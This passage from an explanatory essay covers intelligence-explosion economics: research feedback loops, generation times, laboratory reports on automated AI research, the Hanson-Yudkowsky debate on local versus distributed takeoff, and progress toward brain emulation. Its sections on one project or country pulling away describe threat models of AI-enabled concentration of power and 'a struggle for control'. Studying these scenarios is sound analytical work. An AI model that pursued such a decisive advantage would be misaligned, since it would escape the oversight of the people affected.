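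He describes three possible outcomes. If the tools improve at least as fast as the supply of researchers, the usual models are right. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than technology, growth still explodes, but later. If they improve just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once, but the rate will not keep rising.

Suppose each doubling of software quality also doubles the number of AI researchers and makes the next improvement 1.41 times as hard to find. Whether growth keeps accelerating then depends on how much doubling the number of researchers raises the number who can usefully work at once.

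| Rise in the number who can usefully work at once | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times or more | 71% | Explosion, as in the usual models |
| 1.68 times | 84% | Slower explosion |
| 1.41 times | 100% | Exponential growth |

Nobody has measured this number well. Trammell expects a large jump when machines take over research, because copies of one model can start with the same knowledge and share code and results without years of training. But he notes that copies tend to make the same mistakes, and that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

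This argument applies only to the gains from having more researchers. AI researchers could also become more intelligent and choose better experiments, which would speed up progress even if their number stayed the same. Trammell himself expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, but he thinks forecasts of when it will happen leave out an important unknown.

### The length of each round

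Equations such as Jones's treat progress as continuous, so each improvement immediately starts to help with the next. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a new system before using it for research. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time and shows that it greatly affects the result.

He uses an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and then AI researchers who run on those computers take over improving them. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers are now twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and the speed reaches infinity after four years.

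If no round can take less than a month, the first five doublings take 46.5 months, almost the full four years, and make the computers 32 times as fast. After that, the speed doubles every month. By the end of the fifth year, the computers are about 260,000 times as fast as at the start. Ord proves that if there is any minimum generation time, growth can be faster than exponential but cannot reach infinity by any particular date, however large each improvement is.

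Generation times vary widely. A new scaffold, the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools, can take seconds. A better training method takes months, and a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. Chip research has the largest weight in the condition and some of the longest generation times, so the six-year forecast may be right that progress would accelerate but far too early about when.

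Ord thinks an intelligence explosion could pass through several phases. At first, people do the research and progress is exponential. As AI systems take over, research rounds get shorter and growth speeds up. Once the rounds cannot get shorter, progress becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, progress levels off as the systems approach some limit. Only the second phase would resemble the singularity models, but growth in the third could still be far faster than any on record.

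He also points out that most recent models describe an explosion of efficiency, in which the same chips run more and more researchers. Those researchers may also become more intelligent, so he sees these models as a rough lower limit on what could happen.

### Efficiency and capability

In the standard models, a large enough group of first-year students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible. He distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing.

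A software explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still do limit overall progress. If only capability improves, a fixed number of AI researchers spread themselves over more and more tasks, which produces no more explosive growth than a constant human population would. Tadepalli calculates a return for each, and an explosion requires both to be above one.

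The return on efficiency is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. His central estimates are that each year AI systems did about 2.5 times as much work with the same computing, while the staff of the leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold. Dividing the continuous growth rates gives 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, which is barely enough for an explosion.

Tadepalli measures capability by the time horizon published by the evaluation organisation METR. This is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that an AI system succeeds at in half its attempts. The time horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, and about 46% of its growth came from better software. He estimates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the work that only people could do before. That gives a return on capability of 3.45.

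When he varied all the inputs within plausible ranges, both returns were above one in 49% of his simulations. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. The figure depends on the ranges he chose to cover published estimates, some of which differ by a factor of ten. Estimates of efficiency progress run from 0.09 a year, which would give a return of about 0.1, to 1.17, which would give about 1.4.

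The model also leaves out computing power for experiments, the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu studied. Suppose experiments and researchers each had a weight of one half, with an elasticity of one between them, and computing for experiments had grown fourfold a year. Past research effort would then have grown faster than staff alone, and efficiency would have risen by 0.82% for each 1% of extra effort. With a fixed stock of chips, only the number of AI researchers could grow, and each 1% increase in it would raise efficiency by about 0.41%. An explosion through software alone would then be very unlikely unless ideas got harder to find much more slowly than these figures imply.

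Tadepalli's estimate for capability may also be too high. His calculation implies that better software alone removes more than two thirds of the remaining human-only research each year, which is true only if the length of a task is a good guide to whether AI can do it. Choosing a research direction may take a person a minute and still be harder to automate than a day of programming. METR's test tasks also take people at most about 16 hours, and Ord notes that METR warns against using them to measure longer horizons.

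### What the laboratories report

Direct evidence comes mostly from the companies. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic divided its research on AI models into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and outsiders cannot check the result because the company has not published the list of tasks.

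Anthropic also reported finding no sustained twofold acceleration in progress. Tadepalli's model suggests why, even though AI leads a quarter of the work. It gives the largest increase in research that AI could produce if AI work were free and unlimited and all the human researchers moved to the remaining tasks. The table uses his formula with an elasticity of 0.61, his central value, and with 0.25, which Demirer and colleagues found for AI and human effort in software development.

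| Share of research tasks AI can do | Largest increase, elasticity 0.61 | Largest increase, elasticity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 2.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 50% | 5.9 times | 2.5 times |
| 80% | 62 times | 8.5 times |
| 90% | about 370 times | about 21 times |

At 26%, even unlimited AI work could hardly double the amount of research, and duplicated effort would make the gain in progress smaller. Davidson and colleagues' condition gives a similar result, because 26% of software research adds only 0.26 to a sum that must exceed one. We would therefore expect the lack of acceleration so far under both models. It gives little reassurance about later years, since the possible gains rise steeply as the last human tasks are automated.

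Anthropic's figures also provide a rough test of Tadepalli's return on capability. If AI's share rose from about zero to 26% in six months, the human share fell at a rate of about 44% a year. Using that decline instead of the time horizon to measure capability, and again crediting 46% of the change to software, gives a return of about 0.8 instead of 3.45. Six months of ratings from one company are too little evidence to reject his estimate, and "leading" a task may be a stricter standard than being able to do it. But the comparison makes it less certain that efficiency is the only obstacle.

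OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. The news site Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human help. Such a system could save researchers a lot of time, but it cannot close the feedback loop as long as it depends on them at every stage.

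In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues similarly judge that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough for progress to keep accelerating. Tadepalli explains that they focus on measuring how strongly AI progress responds to its inputs, whereas he derives those responses from a model of research tasks. Their judgement carries some weight because the team includes Halperin, Trammell, Whitfill and Wu, whose own models allow for an explosion.

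### Measurements that would settle the question

The most useful number to know would be how quickly the best AI systems become cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing it would remove 45% of the uncertainty about a software explosion, more than all the other inputs together. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. His best estimate of the rate comes from the prices of open models, but the laboratories could measure it on their own newest models. They would also have to report how much research effort and computing power went into each gain.

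A company could investigate the dispute over computing power by giving similar research teams different numbers of AI agents and different amounts of computing power, and comparing their progress on the same problem. If teams with many agents and few chips kept up, Whitfill and Wu's first estimate would look more realistic. Their second estimate would look more realistic if those teams fell behind no matter how many agents they had.

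Trammell proposes a related test of how many researchers can usefully work at once. Larger and larger groups of agents would work for a fixed time on one clear problem, such as training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. The results would show at what group size additional agents start to duplicate one another's work. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly that limit rises, which is how his three cases differ.

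None of these tests would show how long each round of improvement takes. Ord suggests requiring the leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for a model's main training and the reinforcement learning that follows. Growth rates alone are a poor substitute. If a system's ability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, many economic models would treat this as the start of a singularity, but the same pattern could continue forever without reaching one. If generation times fell from months to weeks and then to days, a long acceleration would become much more likely. If they stayed at several months, each new system could still be a large improvement, but society would have months to respond.

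## Could one project or country pull away from the rest?

Even if AI progress became fast enough to transform the economy, many projects could stay roughly level. Hanson expects this, because he thinks progress comes from many small innovations that spread through trade and copying. Yudkowsky expects one project to pull away, because a few deep insights could compound inside it before anyone else learned of them. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) includes the blog posts in which they argued about this in late 2008. "Foom" is their word for a sudden burst of self-improvement.

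### The debate of 2008

Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools that are good for improving one another. It plans to keep the improved versions to itself until its costs are low enough to take over most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

Hanson compared UberTool to the team of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to make better tools, including better tools for making tools. In 1968 Engelbart showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and videoconferencing. Few teams have ever been so far ahead in such a general technology, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because most tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually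 come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart failed because his team's output did too little to improve the team. A mouse saves an engineer some time but leaves the engineer's brain as it was. In his account, the processes that produce improvements have rarely changed throughout history. Natural selection produced cats without becoming a much better process, and scientists have produced theories with the same kind of brain as the first farmers. A machine that redesigned itself would change the process that produces improvements, so he thought past growth rates were a poor guide to what would follow.

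Hanson replied that this theory fits history badly. It seemed to imply that writing and science, which changed how people think, started the farming and industrial eras. But few early farmers could write, and scientific thinking had appeared in many places without starting an industrial revolution. He guessed that industry depended on networks of specialists, which only a large economy could support. This is a good objection to Yudkowsky's history, but it is weaker evidence about machines, because neither farming nor industry involved a redesigned brain.

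By the end of their debate, Hanson thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about locality, or whether the gains would stay inside one project. He distinguished between an AI system's architecture (its most important and least modular features) and its content (the many small parts that developers can add one at a time). If systems improve mainly by gaining content, and developers share or sell it, the whole industry could grow quickly without anyone getting far ahead. Twenty insights into architecture that each doubled a system's effectiveness would make it about a million times as effective. Hanson thought even this would be nowhere near enough for Yudkowsky's scenario, and he saw no evidence that there were so many powerful insights left to find.

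Yudkowsky expected sharing to be difficult because AI projects in 2008 used such different designs that he could hardly imagine one system passing on what it had learned to another. Changing your own code is also much easier than selling the change to someone whose program works differently. He thought that any AI able to overcome these barriers would already understand AI well enough to do its own research, so an intelligence explosion might start before much trade did. He also complained that Hanson treated machine minds as "black boxes", cheaper than people but never larger or better designed.

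Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in person in June 2011, and the online guide *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* lists another post by Hanson from 2014. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky claimed support from a DeepMind program that had learned Go by playing against itself. Its simple, general method had beaten programs that learned from human games, which suggested that architecture could matter more than content. One participant in a later discussion, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, wrote that game-playing AI has so far been an exception. Another thought computing power had mattered more than Yudkowsky's view would predict. That helps Hanson's case, because a rival can buy chips more easily than it can work out a secret method.

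### What happens to a ten per cent lead

Suppose two projects improve according to the same formula, neither learns from the other, and the follower starts at 90% of the leader's level. The table shows the follower's level each time the leader reaches a milestone.

| Leader's level | Follower, slowing growth (dx/dt = √x) | Follower, exponential growth (dx/dt = x) | Follower, hyperbolic growth (dx/dt = x²) |
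|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.86 | 1.8 | 1.64 |
| 10 | 9.7 | 9 | 4.7 |
| 100 | 99 | 90 | 8.3 |
| 1,000 | 997 | 900 | 8.9 |

With slowing growth, the follower almost catches up. With exponential growth, it stays at 90% of the leader's level. With hyperbolic growth, it falls to about 8% by the time the leader reaches 100, and to less than 1% when the leader reaches 1,000.

Yet in the hyperbolic case, as in Bostrom's example of two rivals six months apart, the follower never falls further behind in time. If the leader's first doubling takes a year, the follower reaches every level about 12 weeks after the leader. That delay matters little when a doubling takes a year, but by the end the leader grows from about 8 to 100 in those 12 weeks.

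Copying reduces the gap but may not close it. If the follower could copy every advance a month late, it would be at about 20 when the leader reached 100. With a delay of one week, it would be at about 51. As the leader sped up further, even a one-week delay would leave the follower far behind.

The gap would stop growing if progress became exponential again, as Ord expects once the rounds of research cannot get any shorter. If this happened at level 10, the leader would stay about three times as capable as the follower. That could be enough to win a war, but it is far smaller than the hundredfold gap in the last row of the table.

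The example also assumes that each project improves by its own efforts alone. Hoffman, in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, points out that self-improvement leads to a single winner only if it is faster than trading with everyone else. In his model, an AI's ability depends on hardware H, which it buys with its earnings, and software S, which it writes for itself:

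ability = S^α × H^β

The AI gains most by spending a share α/(α+β) of its effort on its own software and the rest on earning money. If α is 0.75 and β is 0.25, it spends three quarters of its effort on software, regardless of the price of hardware. If α and β add up to more than one, growth is hyperbolic.

A project could trade heavily and still build a private lead in software, but the model assumes that nobody sells software improvements. Hoffman notes that if projects licensed their algorithms, anyone could assemble an up-to-date AI whenever it was profitable, which would make a single winner unlikely.

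### The conditions for a local or distributed takeoff

By 2013 Yudkowsky had turned the disagreement into two lists of conditions. He began with two examples of how sharing affects a lead. China's economy was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at about 3%, because China could cheaply import knowledge that others had produced. Our ancestors, by contrast, kept moving further ahead of chimpanzees, because their useful mutations could not spread to another species.

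| Condition | Fully local takeoff | Fully distributed takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Design of AI systems | Too varied to share improvements | Similar enough to trade improvements |
| Research results | Mostly secret | Mostly published or sold |
| Leading projects | Few | Very many |
| Source of an AI's improvement | Mainly its own work, starting with an unshared insight | Mainly the rest of the industry |
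| Very large systems | Stay unified | Split into parts with their own goals |
| Small leads | Grow enormously near the end | Stay small as others catch up |

The number of projects, how much they share and how similar their designs are can vary independently. Three companies could publish everything, or a thousand could keep secrets. Projects with similar designs could refuse to share, and a single leak would then help a rival much more than if their designs differed. A project years ahead of everyone else could also have a very large AI that split into conflicting parts.

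High enough returns on self-improvement would outweigh most of the other conditions. Yudkowsky gives a deliberately extreme example in which a simple trick produces superintelligence within five seconds. Even with many projects, no rival is likely to find the same trick in that time, and the discoverer would gain more by using it than by selling it. The main exception would be if large minds always broke up. He leaned towards a local takeoff mostly because he expected very high returns.

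He was less sure about the variety of designs. Open-source chess programs had improved faster because their developers shared ideas. That example and Hanson's argument that successful methods would drive out the rest had persuaded him to take a distributed takeoff more seriously. He also thought the balance between a concentrated and a distributed takeoff might be close enough that policy could determine the outcome.

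### The evidence by 2026

Hanson has been much closer to the truth about the variety of designs. Nearly all leading language models are variants of the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. Yudkowsky expected AIs to relearn lessons from data instead of trading what they had learned, and distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs, works roughly that way. But he expected this to keep gains local, whereas distillation helps followers catch up.

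The Chinese company DeepSeek showed how quickly a method can spread. OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1, a similar model that anyone could download, about four months later. According to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), OpenAI's announcement alone made such systems much easier to reproduce, because it included a graph of how performance rose as the model used more computing power to answer.

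Most gains have also been small. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) report in *From AGI to ASI* that better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given performance about threefold each year, and attribute this largely to many incremental changes. At that rate, ten years would bring about a 59,000-fold improvement, or nearly sixteen of the doublings in Hanson's example. So software has improved greatly, as Yudkowsky's argument requires, but mostly in the small steps that Hanson expected.

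However, small improvements do not have to spread. A company that kept a year of them secret would get as much from its chips as a rival with three times as many. If one company's automated researchers began to produce thousands of such improvements, it could pull away without a single deep insight. Neither man argued for this in 2008, but it now looks like the most plausible way for a local takeoff to happen.

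Secrecy and the number of leading projects fit the local list better. Only a handful of companies can afford to train the most capable models, and most publish few details of how they do it. Computing power is concentrated too. In a 2025 survey of AI supercomputers, Epoch AI found that about three quarters of the computing power it could trace was in the United States and about 15% was in China. But several American companies own the US share, so the concentration favours one country more than any one project.

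The lead among publicly available models has changed often. OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed ahead for about a year after its release in March 2023. On 17 November 2025, xAI's Grok 4.1 took first place on LMArena, which ranks models by people's votes between anonymous answers. Google's Gemini 3 Pro overtook Grok 4.1 the next day.

Rankings like this leave out what companies keep private, and they compare abilities at only one moment. In the hyperbolic example, the follower is still at 82% of the leader's level after the leader's first doubling, so a ranking made then would show a close race about a year before the leader was twelve times as capable.

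Older AI abilities spread even when the newest stay private. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed test score has fallen 5- to 13-fold a year since 2023. They expect the work that today's AI can do to become a commodity with interchangeable suppliers, except in contests such as defending against cyberattacks, where each side may need the most advanced models. A struggle for control would be another such contest, so cheap access to last year's AI might do little for those who had fallen behind.

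### Whether one country could outgrow the others

A country could combine the chips, talent and factories of many companies. Forethought considers whether the leading country could gain a decisive advantage through economic growth alone. If machines did both mental and physical work, more output would pay for more machine workers, and growth could become hyperbolic, with larger economies growing faster than smaller ones.

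Trade complicates this, because countries that trade freely grow as one economy. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it stopped trading with a united rest of the world, and both followed the hyperbolic formula, its share would fall to about 5% by the time the rest had grown tenfold. A country or trading bloc has to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the others. A bloc with 60% would have 86% after growing tenfold and 98% after growing a hundredfold.

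One country might reach that threshold through an early lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. The figure presumably comes from multiplying the ratio of American output to everyone else's by eight, since multiplying a 25% share by eight would give more than 100%. Together, the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

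A country that cut off trade would lose output, because no country makes everything it needs. For example, chipmakers everywhere depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Forethought imagines that a sudden break might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. If output then doubled every year, the leader would recover in about 19 months, and it could lose less by separating gradually. But some countries might lose more than others. If a country with 60% of world output lost two thirds of its production while the others lost only one third, its share would drop to 43% and the others would outgrow it.

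Forethought thinks the strongest objection to one country pulling away is that others can copy it. Countries behind the frontier can grow quickly by adopting what others have already discovered, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. Foreign companies can train models on an AI's answers, and they can buy robots and take them apart. To prevent this, the leading country's government would have to block profitable sales by its own companies, which would make the country poorer in the short run.

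Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. An American AI company might earn the most by instructing German workers to build robots in German factories, which would then build more robots there. American companies might still take much of the profit, especially if only one of them had the best AI. But Germany could tax the robots or take them over, because they would be on its territory.

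Industrial history gives some support to both answers. Coefficient Giving's *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth* points out that Britain's output per person was about 5 times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today. Technology can therefore exist for two centuries without closing the gap between countries. But a leader's most dangerous rivals would be large countries with strong industries, and Britain failed to stay ahead of those.

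Copying might become harder if AI systems replaced human AI researchers. In a comment on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, one reader argues that leaks and spying would decline sharply, because no human employee would know the important secrets. The reader thinks even a small nation could then outgrow the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked it or imposed a strong embargo. This seems too confident. A spy who stole the model would get a copy of the whole research staff, and nobody knows whether a defender's AI would improve faster than an attacker's.

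The lead would also have to last after software stopped improving. If AI research ran into limits after a year or two, followers could reach the same level while the leader was still building factories. Forethought suggests that a leader could make a temporary advantage permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. Even if each country claimed space in proportion to its output, the leader would keep its larger share after everyone else had copied its technology.

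A single company would find this harder. Forethought puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. A company that started with $1 trillion would have to double it nine times to own more than everyone else put together. With monthly doublings this would take nine months, perhaps short enough to finish before rivals matched its AI. With yearly doublings, which Forethought originally thought more likely in the early stages, it would take nine years. Forethought later thought faster doubling more plausible because the company might have much better AI than first assumed. The company would still need its government to tolerate a private firm with so much industrial power.

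### Export controls and agreements to slow down

Export controls on AI chips limit what followers can do with the methods they copy. Forethought thinks the most likely way for a bloc to outgrow the rest would be for the United States and its allies to extend these controls against authoritarian countries. Shared ideology would help hold the bloc together, because members would have less reason to fear that a majority would later exclude them in the same way. Controls also encourage the excluded countries to build their own chip industry, and those countries can learn from existing chips.

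The effect of an agreement to slow development would depend on who joined. If only the leader in the hyperbolic example stopped, it would lose its whole lead in 12 weeks. If everyone slowed to half speed, copying would become more effective, because stealing or reproducing a method would take as long as before, but the leader would advance less in that time. The follower who copied each advance a month late would then be at about 33, instead of 20, when the leader reached 100. A shared slowdown would therefore favour a distributed takeoff if everyone kept to it and information still leaked.

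Governments could also take direct steps to keep power spread out. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends distributing data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the most advanced AI available to many parties. This would make it harder for one country to pull away, but it would also give thieves more places to steal from.

### Observations that would favour each side

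Hanson's view would gain support if rivals kept reproducing each major advance within a few months even after AI systems did most of the research. It would gain more if companies kept selling their best models soon after training them, because this would show that selling the models earned more than keeping them for private use. Frequent changes of leader would be weaker evidence, since they could continue until shortly before one project pulled away.

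Yudkowsky's view would gain support if one company's internal models began to improve faster than its rivals' while the company released less and less. The best measure would be how many months rivals would need to match the leader's current unreleased systems, and how much those systems improve each month. A steady four-month gap would be reassuring if abilities doubled once a year but alarming if they doubled every month, because the leader would then be 16 times as capable as its rivals.

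To judge whether one country could pull away, it would help to know where new robots and chip factories are being built and who controls them. If most appeared outside the country with the best AI, Forethought's argument about German factories would look right. If most were concentrated in one bloc that refused to export them, that bloc might start to outgrow the rest even if its rivals' AI were nearly as good.

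## Will brain emulations arrive before other human-level AI?

Hanson's emulation scenario depends on whether scientists copy the human brain before companies build a machine of equal ability. If the companies succeed first, the earliest emulations will enter an economy that already has plenty of machine workers.

### Copying a brain without understanding the mind

In a 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson guessed that the best chance of advanced machine intelligence within a century was to copy the brain without trying to understand the mind. This requires scans that show every part of every neuron, models of how each type of part turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and cheap hardware. He expected the scans and hardware within a few decades. The models might take longer, but researchers had already made some with modest effort, and he saw no reason the rest would be harder.

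Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality* likens brain emulation to moving a program to a new computer. An engineer moving a program can look up what the old processor does with each instruction, but nobody has such a manual for brain cells.

Hanson also has an economic reason to expect emulations to come first. Minds, like languages and legal codes, contain a huge amount of detail that has adapted to the world around them, and anyone who builds one from scratch has to reinvent that detail. On this basis, Hanson made an even-odds bet with Joshua Fox that emulations will be the first kind of general machine intelligence to dominate. Each man staked whatever $3,000 invested in an American stock fund would be worth when the bet is settled.

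This is a good argument against writing a mind by hand, but language models acquire some human detail another way, by learning from what people write. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, imagine a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up. They call this a simulation because it matches what the person writes without reproducing the causes inside the brain. An emulation has to reproduce those causes too. For most jobs, however, an employer needs good work rather than a particular person's memories.

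### How much computing an em would need

The hardware an emulation needs depends on how much biological detail matters. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated it for several levels of detail in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008). The last column of the table converts five of their figures into numbers of Nvidia H100 chips, at 67 trillion operations per second each.

| What the model has to include | Operations per second | H100 chips |
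|---|---|---|
| Neurons that fire, and their connections | 10^18 | 15,000 |
| Electrical activity in each part of a neuron | 10^22 | 150 million |
| Chemical concentrations inside cells | 10^25 | 150 billion |
| Amounts of each protein | 10^26 | 1.5 trillion |
| Every single molecule | 10^43 | about 10^29 |

Most of the experts at the roadmap's workshop thought that one of the first three rows would be enough. The computing power required still varies ten-million-fold across those rows. If the price of computing halves every two years, an em that needs the third row would become affordable about 46 years later than one that needs only the first.

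A more recent estimate is close to the first row. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 essay, estimates that running one em at human speed would take 10,000 to 40,000 H100s. Its author used an AI model for many of the calculations. Most of the chips would be needed for their memory, because the program has to store the state of every synapse. At 20,000 chips per em, the essay's projected stock of AI chips at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 ems.

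If each chip rents for $2 an hour, an em that needs 20,000 chips would cost $40,000 an hour. To compete with a lawyer who earns $40 an hour, it would have to become 1,000 times cheaper, which would take 20 years if computing prices halve every two years. Special-purpose chips could shorten this, but the first ems would probably be used for scientific research rather than as workers.

### What scientists have mapped

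A connectome is a map of all the connections between neurons in a nervous system. Scientists slice a dead brain into very thin sections, photograph them with an electron microscope, and trace each neuron from one image to the next. By late 2025 they had complete maps only for small animals.

| Animal | Neurons | Mapped so far |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | The whole nervous system, about ten times |
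| Adult fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | A whole female brain, and a male brain with its nerve cord |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, with 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses |
| Human | 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the brain |

The mouse sample is about 0.2% of a mouse brain, and people have checked only a small fraction of its neurons for tracing errors. In the human sample, they have fully checked 104 of roughly 16,000 neurons. Experts took more than three and a half hours to correct each neuron. At that rate, correcting a whole human brain would take about 300 billion hours.

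AI is quickly reducing this work. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the full cost of mapping fell from $16,500 per neuron for the first worm connectome, published in 1986, to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the report, projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would reduce the total to $86 billion.

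That projection assumes new methods will work on much larger brains. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and cost at least $7 billion. Maximilian Schons, a co-author of the report, now thinks five years and $100 million might be enough, or about $1.40 per neuron. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, he credits a gel that swells brain tissue until the connections are visible under an ordinary light microscope, protein labels that give each neuron its own colour, and a Google program that traces neurons automatically. Nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain this way.

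### What a wiring map leaves out

The roundworm is the clearest example of why a wiring map alone may not be enough to emulate a brain. Scientists have had its complete connectome for about 40 years but still cannot emulate its 302 neurons faithfully. The best simulated worms crawl realistically but cannot learn.

An electron microscope shows the shape of a synapse but reveals little about which receptors it contains, and those receptors help determine the connection's strength. It also misses most of the chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons behave. Zanichelli and colleagues say that nobody knows which of these details an emulation needs.

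Recordings of living brains could fill some of the gaps, because researchers could adjust a model until its activity matched the recordings. But nobody has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once. The best recordings cover about half of the worm's neurons and about 80% of a zebrafish larva's brain, usually too slowly to catch every signal. For mammals, physical limits may rule out complete recordings. A 2026 review led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick also concludes that measurement limits brain models more than computing power does, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*.

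Learning may be the hardest part to copy. Synapses change over hours and days, but imaging them in detail destroys the tissue, so scientists can look at each synapse only once. Most brain models avoid the problem by keeping every connection fixed. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, such a model might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not form new memories. It could not do the work of even Hanson's short-lived spurs, since a plumber on a two-hour job has to remember which pipe he has just repaired.

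According to the essay, an em whose learning rules were only slightly wrong would change much as a long-term drug user does. It would be recognisable, but with a different personality and emotional reactions. Employers could still use it for short tasks by going back to the original copy each time, but it would be much less suitable for the long careers that Hanson describes.

### Large simulations and the "uploaded" fly

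Some brain simulations are already very large. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* reports that the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku ran a model of a mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 2025. Its builders used databases of mouse cells and connections, not the wiring of one particular mouse. Tangermann's *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* describes a German team that showed it could run a network as large as the human cortex, with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex objects in the same article that matching the brain's size is not enough to simulate the brain. These projects are good evidence about hardware, but they make little progress on the other two requirements.

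Models that use the fly's real wiring have had more relevant success, correctly predicting how neurons respond in the feeding and grooming circuits. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems claimed much more. It said it had connected an emulation of more than 125,000 neurons to a virtual body, which then produced several behaviours, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body*. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, writes that Eon's chief executive seemed to confirm that the company had uploaded a fly, and calls for agreed standards to test such claims.

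Neuroscientists were not convinced. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* asks how the brain could have controlled the body when the model seemed to lack the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Eon explained that it had combined existing models of the brain and body. In *The digital sphinx: Can a worm brain control a fly body?*, critics built a deliberately absurd model of a brain and body and trained it until it also moved convincingly, so lifelike movement is poor evidence that anyone has copied a brain.

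Hanson is an adviser to Eon. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reports that he reposted a comment by another adviser, Kenneth Hayworth, who had told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence.

### Which is likely to come first

Schons expects the first emulation of a human brain within the next few decades, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a similar estimate. An online guide, *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*, cites Sandberg's median forecast of 2064. Emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within a decade and cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

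Designed AI is already doing paid work, and by August 2026 it led about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research, by the company's own ratings. Funding also favours designed AI. Fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, and basic neuroscience receives about $0.5 billion a year, while the largest technology firms invest hundreds of billions. A new project at Stanford University may not change which arrives first. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) says the project will train a model on brain data that scientists plan to collect over five years, which sounds closer to a simulation than an emulation.

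Hanson has long thought that designed AI is much further away than most AI researchers believe. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, he estimated that a typical branch of AI would take two to four centuries to reach human ability at past rates of progress. Later, in *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, when the text generator GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were making news, he put his median date for human-level AI at about 2150 and thought emulations "a bit more likely" than language models to get there first. He may have shortened his forecast since then, because the 2024 podcast notes in The Cognitive Revolution's *From Poetry to Programming* list "full human level AI in the next 60-90 years" as a topic.

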